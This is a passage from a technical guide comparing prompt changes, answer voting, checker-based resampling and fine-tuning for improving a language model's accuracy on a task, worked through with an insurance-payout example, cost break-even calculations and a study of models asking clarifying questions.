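The stronger model's solutions supplied new information, so this gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but that the new behaviour comes from combining rewards with search, interaction or new information. Models may also fail to learn from reward alone. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models never learned some examples, even though some of their replies to those examples earned a reward.

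If a model can do every step of a task but never combines them, a prompt that lists the steps in order might produce the first correct solutions for reinforcement learning with GRPO to reward, much as prompts found by search did in Lu and colleagues' method. If the model cannot do one of the steps, the list is unlikely to be enough.

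## Choosing a method for a given task

The best way to choose a method is usually to look at how the model fails. A model that writes correct answers in the wrong format needs a different method from one that keeps making the same mistake, even if both have the same accuracy.

Suppose a travel insurer wants a model to read a claim and the relevant policy clauses, then work out the payout in dollars. Staff have labelled 400 claims for development and set aside another 600 as a test set. The insurer will use the model if it gets at least 80% of new claims right.

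### Sorting the failures

The developer samples 16 replies to each development question, which costs $64 at $0.01 a reply. Under strict scoring, 60% of the replies are correct. The developer then sorts the questions by what went wrong.

| Result over 16 replies | Questions | Replies correct | First remedy | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 160 | 100% | None needed | – |
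| Right, but often unreadable | 40 | 20% | Specify the format, or make the grading program more tolerant | Many replies are still unreadable |
| Right answer most common, but sometimes missed | 90 | 70% | Vote over several replies | The vote does no better than one greedy reply |
| Right answer present, but outvoted | 50 | 18% | Add missing rules to the instruction, then try a prompt search | The same wrong answer still wins |
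| Right answer never produced | 60 | 0% | Check the answer key, add missing facts, then train on worked solutions | The trained model still fails on new questions of this kind |

Fixing the format raises accuracy to 68%. Voting could then raise it to 72.5% at most, because voting selects the most common answer even when it is wrong. The developer should therefore work on the instruction before paying for extra replies.

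The right answers to these questions were outvoted because the model subtracts the customer's deductible before it applies the policy limit, while this insurer subtracts it afterwards. Adding one sentence to the prompt to correct this makes the right answer the most common one for 40 of these questions, and for 20 others that the model had never solved. A single reply now scores 80% on the development set and 78% on the test set, while a vote over eight replies scores 86% and 84%. The 95% interval for the vote's test score runs from about 81% to 87%, so the voted prompt meets the insurer's requirement.

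If no instruction had worked, a program that checks answers might have picked out the correct replies. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that a checker which sometimes accepts wrong answers limits accuracy, however many replies the model writes. Suppose 18% of replies are correct, and the checker accepts all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted replies that are correct is then

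$$\frac{0.18}{0.18+0.82\times0.10}\approx69\%,$$

and drawing more replies does not change it.

Sampling 16 replies can also miss a rare correct answer. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each try has about a 44% chance of failing all 16 times. Drawing another 240 replies to each of the 60 unsolved questions would cost $144 and find a correct answer in most such cases.

Extra replies do much less to improve the estimate of average accuracy. Replies to one question tend to be right or wrong together, because some questions are easier than others. Bay and Yearick calculate that $n$ replies per question are worth only

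$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two replies to the same question. They measured correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 on GSM8K and MATH. At 0.5, 16 replies are worth fewer than two. Someone who wants narrower error bars should label more questions.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends comparing coverage over 256 replies before and after training. If the developer later trains the model, this comparison can show whether the training helped with the last group.

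### Lucky guesses

The insurer's answers are dollar amounts, which are hard to guess. On four-option multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses would leave the "never produced" group almost empty, even if the model knew nothing.

The developer can instead ask how many correct replies would be unlikely by chance. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) works this out for repeated guesses. With a chance $r$ of guessing correctly, the probability of at least $c$ correct replies in $n$ tries is

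$$\sum_{j=c}^{n}\binom{n}{j}r^j(1-r)^{n-j}.$$

Random guessing on a four-option question gives eight or more correct answers in 16 tries 2.7% of the time, so it would still happen on about 11 of 400 questions.

Free-form answers can be guessable too. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated sampling with a list of the most common answers in a benchmark's training data. The 1,000 most common answers, chosen without looking at the question, included the right one for 73% of 128 MATH problems. A thousand replies from Llama-3-70B included it for 97%, and ten of its replies plus 990 listed answers included it for 91%.

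They correct for this by dividing the gain over guessing by the largest gain possible. If coverage is $C$ and the guessing strategy reaches $G$, corrected coverage is

$$\frac{C-G}{1-G}.$$

Llama-3-70B scored $(0.97-0.73)/0.27$, or about 89%. All the models in the older Pythia family scored below zero. The researchers read ten correct answers from one Pythia model and found faulty reasoning in nine.

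Reducing lucky guesses is better than correcting for them. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the options from several questions. Pooling five questions with four options each gives 20 options, which lowers the chance of guessing any one answer from 25% to 5%. At least one of sixteen guesses would still be right 56% of the time, so for this kind of diagnosis it is safer to remove the options where the question allows it.

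### When training pays for itself

Suppose fine-tuning would make a single reply as accurate as the vote. Voting over eight replies adds $0.07 to the cost of each question, so a training run that costs $700 pays for itself after 10,000 questions. If the developer also has to spend $2,000 on labels, it takes about 38,600 questions. In general, the number of questions needed is

$$\frac{\text{training}+\text{labelling}}{\text{cost of a voted answer}-\text{cost of a fine-tuned answer}}.$$

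A fine-tuned model can also cost more to run. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, answers from fine-tuned Gemini models, starting with Gemini 3, cost 1.5 times as much as answers from the originals. At that rate, a fine-tuned answer would cost $0.015, and the $2,700 would take about 41,500 questions to recover. If a single prompted reply is already accurate enough, training never pays for itself at that price unless it also shortens the prompt. Stopping a vote early also makes training less attractive. If the vote needs four replies on average, training breaks even at 90,000 questions at the original price of $0.01 per answer.

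The insurer handles 3,000 claims a month, so voting costs an extra $210 a month and training would take about 13 months to pay off. But staff check the model's drafts anyway, and each payout they confirm or correct becomes a labelled example. The insurer should start with the voted prompt and consider training once it has enough examples. A $700 training run with no labelling costs could then pay for itself in a little over three months.

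Time matters as well as money. A developer can change an instruction in an afternoon, while labelling data and training the model may take weeks. Voting over several replies adds little delay if they are generated in parallel, although the system has to wait for the slowest one.

Fine-tuned models also need upkeep. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 14 January 2027, with three months' notice, and fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A prompt may also need revision when the model changes, but the developer can test it on the replacement straight away. The labels usually remain useful, so replacing a fine-tuned model costs less than building the first one, provided the developer can fine-tune the new model.

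### Which models can be fine-tuned

In late 2026, many users of the strongest models can change only the prompt. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Even before this, only GPT-4.1 models were available for training on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning, according to a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers in February 2026, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*.

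Other large providers mostly offer fine-tuning for smaller or older models. As of August, Google Cloud sold access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 but listed no price for fine-tuning them. For Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. Bedrock also offers reinforcement learning for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

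Open-weight models offer more choice, including some very large ones. The table gives prices from Google Cloud and from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. The last column is the cost of training for three passes over 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each.

| Model | Provider | Price per million training tokens | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $192 |
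| GLM-5.3 | Thinking Machines | $14.58 | $87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Thinking Machines | $4.98 | $30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Thinking Machines | $0.74 | $4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking Machines | $0.44 | $3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google Cloud | $25.00 | $150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud | $10.00 | $60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud | $3.00 | $18 |

One training run on examples therefore costs much less than $2,000 of labels, and a $700 budget is enough to try several learning rates. Reinforcement learning can cost much more because the model has to generate the replies it learns from. Tiwari and colleagues used about 280,000 replies on CodeIO. If each had 1,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would cost about $290 for Qwen3-8B at Thinking Machines' prices, but about $16,000 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

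Open weights also reduce the upkeep problem but don't remove it. Thinking Machines retired more than 15 models on 12 June 2026, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. A developer who saved the adapter can still run it with the original weights elsewhere, but needs to find suitable hardware.

### Small fine-tuned models against prompted frontier models

Because of these restrictions, the practical choice is often between prompting a strong model and fine-tuning a weaker one. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) makes this comparison on clarifying questions. If an assistant has just recommended two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card", the assistant should ask which one. But if the conversation already makes the meaning clear, asking wastes the user's time.

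The IBM researchers used LoRA to train 3-billion-parameter Granite models on 3,509 examples. They tested these models and seven prompted models on 383 conversations, some with messages that looked ambiguous but were clear in context.

| Model | Ambiguous (104) | Plainly clear (200) | Clear in context (79) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
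| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning raised the same Granite model's accuracy by almost 32 points. GPT-5.6 Sol caught two more of the ambiguous messages than the fine-tuned model did, but it asked needless questions about 96 of the 279 clear ones, compared with four for the fine-tuned model. Those needless questions brought its overall score down to about what a program would get by calling every message clear.

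The fine-tuned model also wrote better questions when it recognised an ambiguity. Its F1 score for listing the right options was 89.0%, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although each model was scored only on the messages it had flagged.

These results do not show how well the frontier models could do with a better prompt. Every prompted model received the same instructions, with no solved examples, and He and colleagues did not search for better instructions. The instructions said little about how to treat messages that only look ambiguous, and a few added rules might have prevented many of the needless questions. Whether a message counts as ambiguous is also partly a matter of convention. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations and disagreed on four, all among the 20 in the "clear in context" group. The fine-tuned model's score of 96.2% on that group suggests that it had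 learned the dataset's conventions, which a prompt might also have explained.

Fine-tuning kept its advantage on new subjects. The other fine-tuned model, Granite-4.0-micro, scored 92.6% on banking conversations and 90.2% on telecoms, while the best prompted models scored 70.4% and 71.9%. But the researchers built the new ambiguous examples in much the same way as the training examples, so the model could have relied on traces of that process. A sample of real user messages would be a better test.

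Leaving messages that only look ambiguous out of the training data lowered Granite-4.0-micro's accuracy on messages of that kind from 87.3% to 35.4%, but lowered its overall accuracy only from 92.4% to 84.6%. A developer who fine-tunes a model should include such near misses in the training data and score them separately.

### Combining methods and stopping

Methods combine best when they fix different failures. The insurer's new rule changed the most common answer on some questions, and voting then removed occasional slips on others. After each change, the developer should draw new samples and sort the remaining failures again, because an earlier fix may have made the next one unnecessary. For example, fine-tuning might remove the slips that justified the vote. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, optimising the prompt and weights together added 2 to 3 points over reinforcement learning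 alone. Joint optimisation therefore makes sense mainly when those points are valuable and the model will always run with its trained prompt.

The insurer can stop once the test score meets its requirement. If the score falls short, the developer needs to decide which methods to abandon. If a paired comparison shows that a method's likely gain is too small to matter, more work on it is hard to justify. If development scores keep rising but scores on new questions do not, the developer should stop searching for prompts and collect more questions.

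Disagreement about the correct labels is a reason to hold off on both prompting and fine-tuning. For example, if two experienced claims handlers give different payouts for one claim in five, the insurer needs to settle its payout rules before anyone can write them into a prompt or train a model to follow them.
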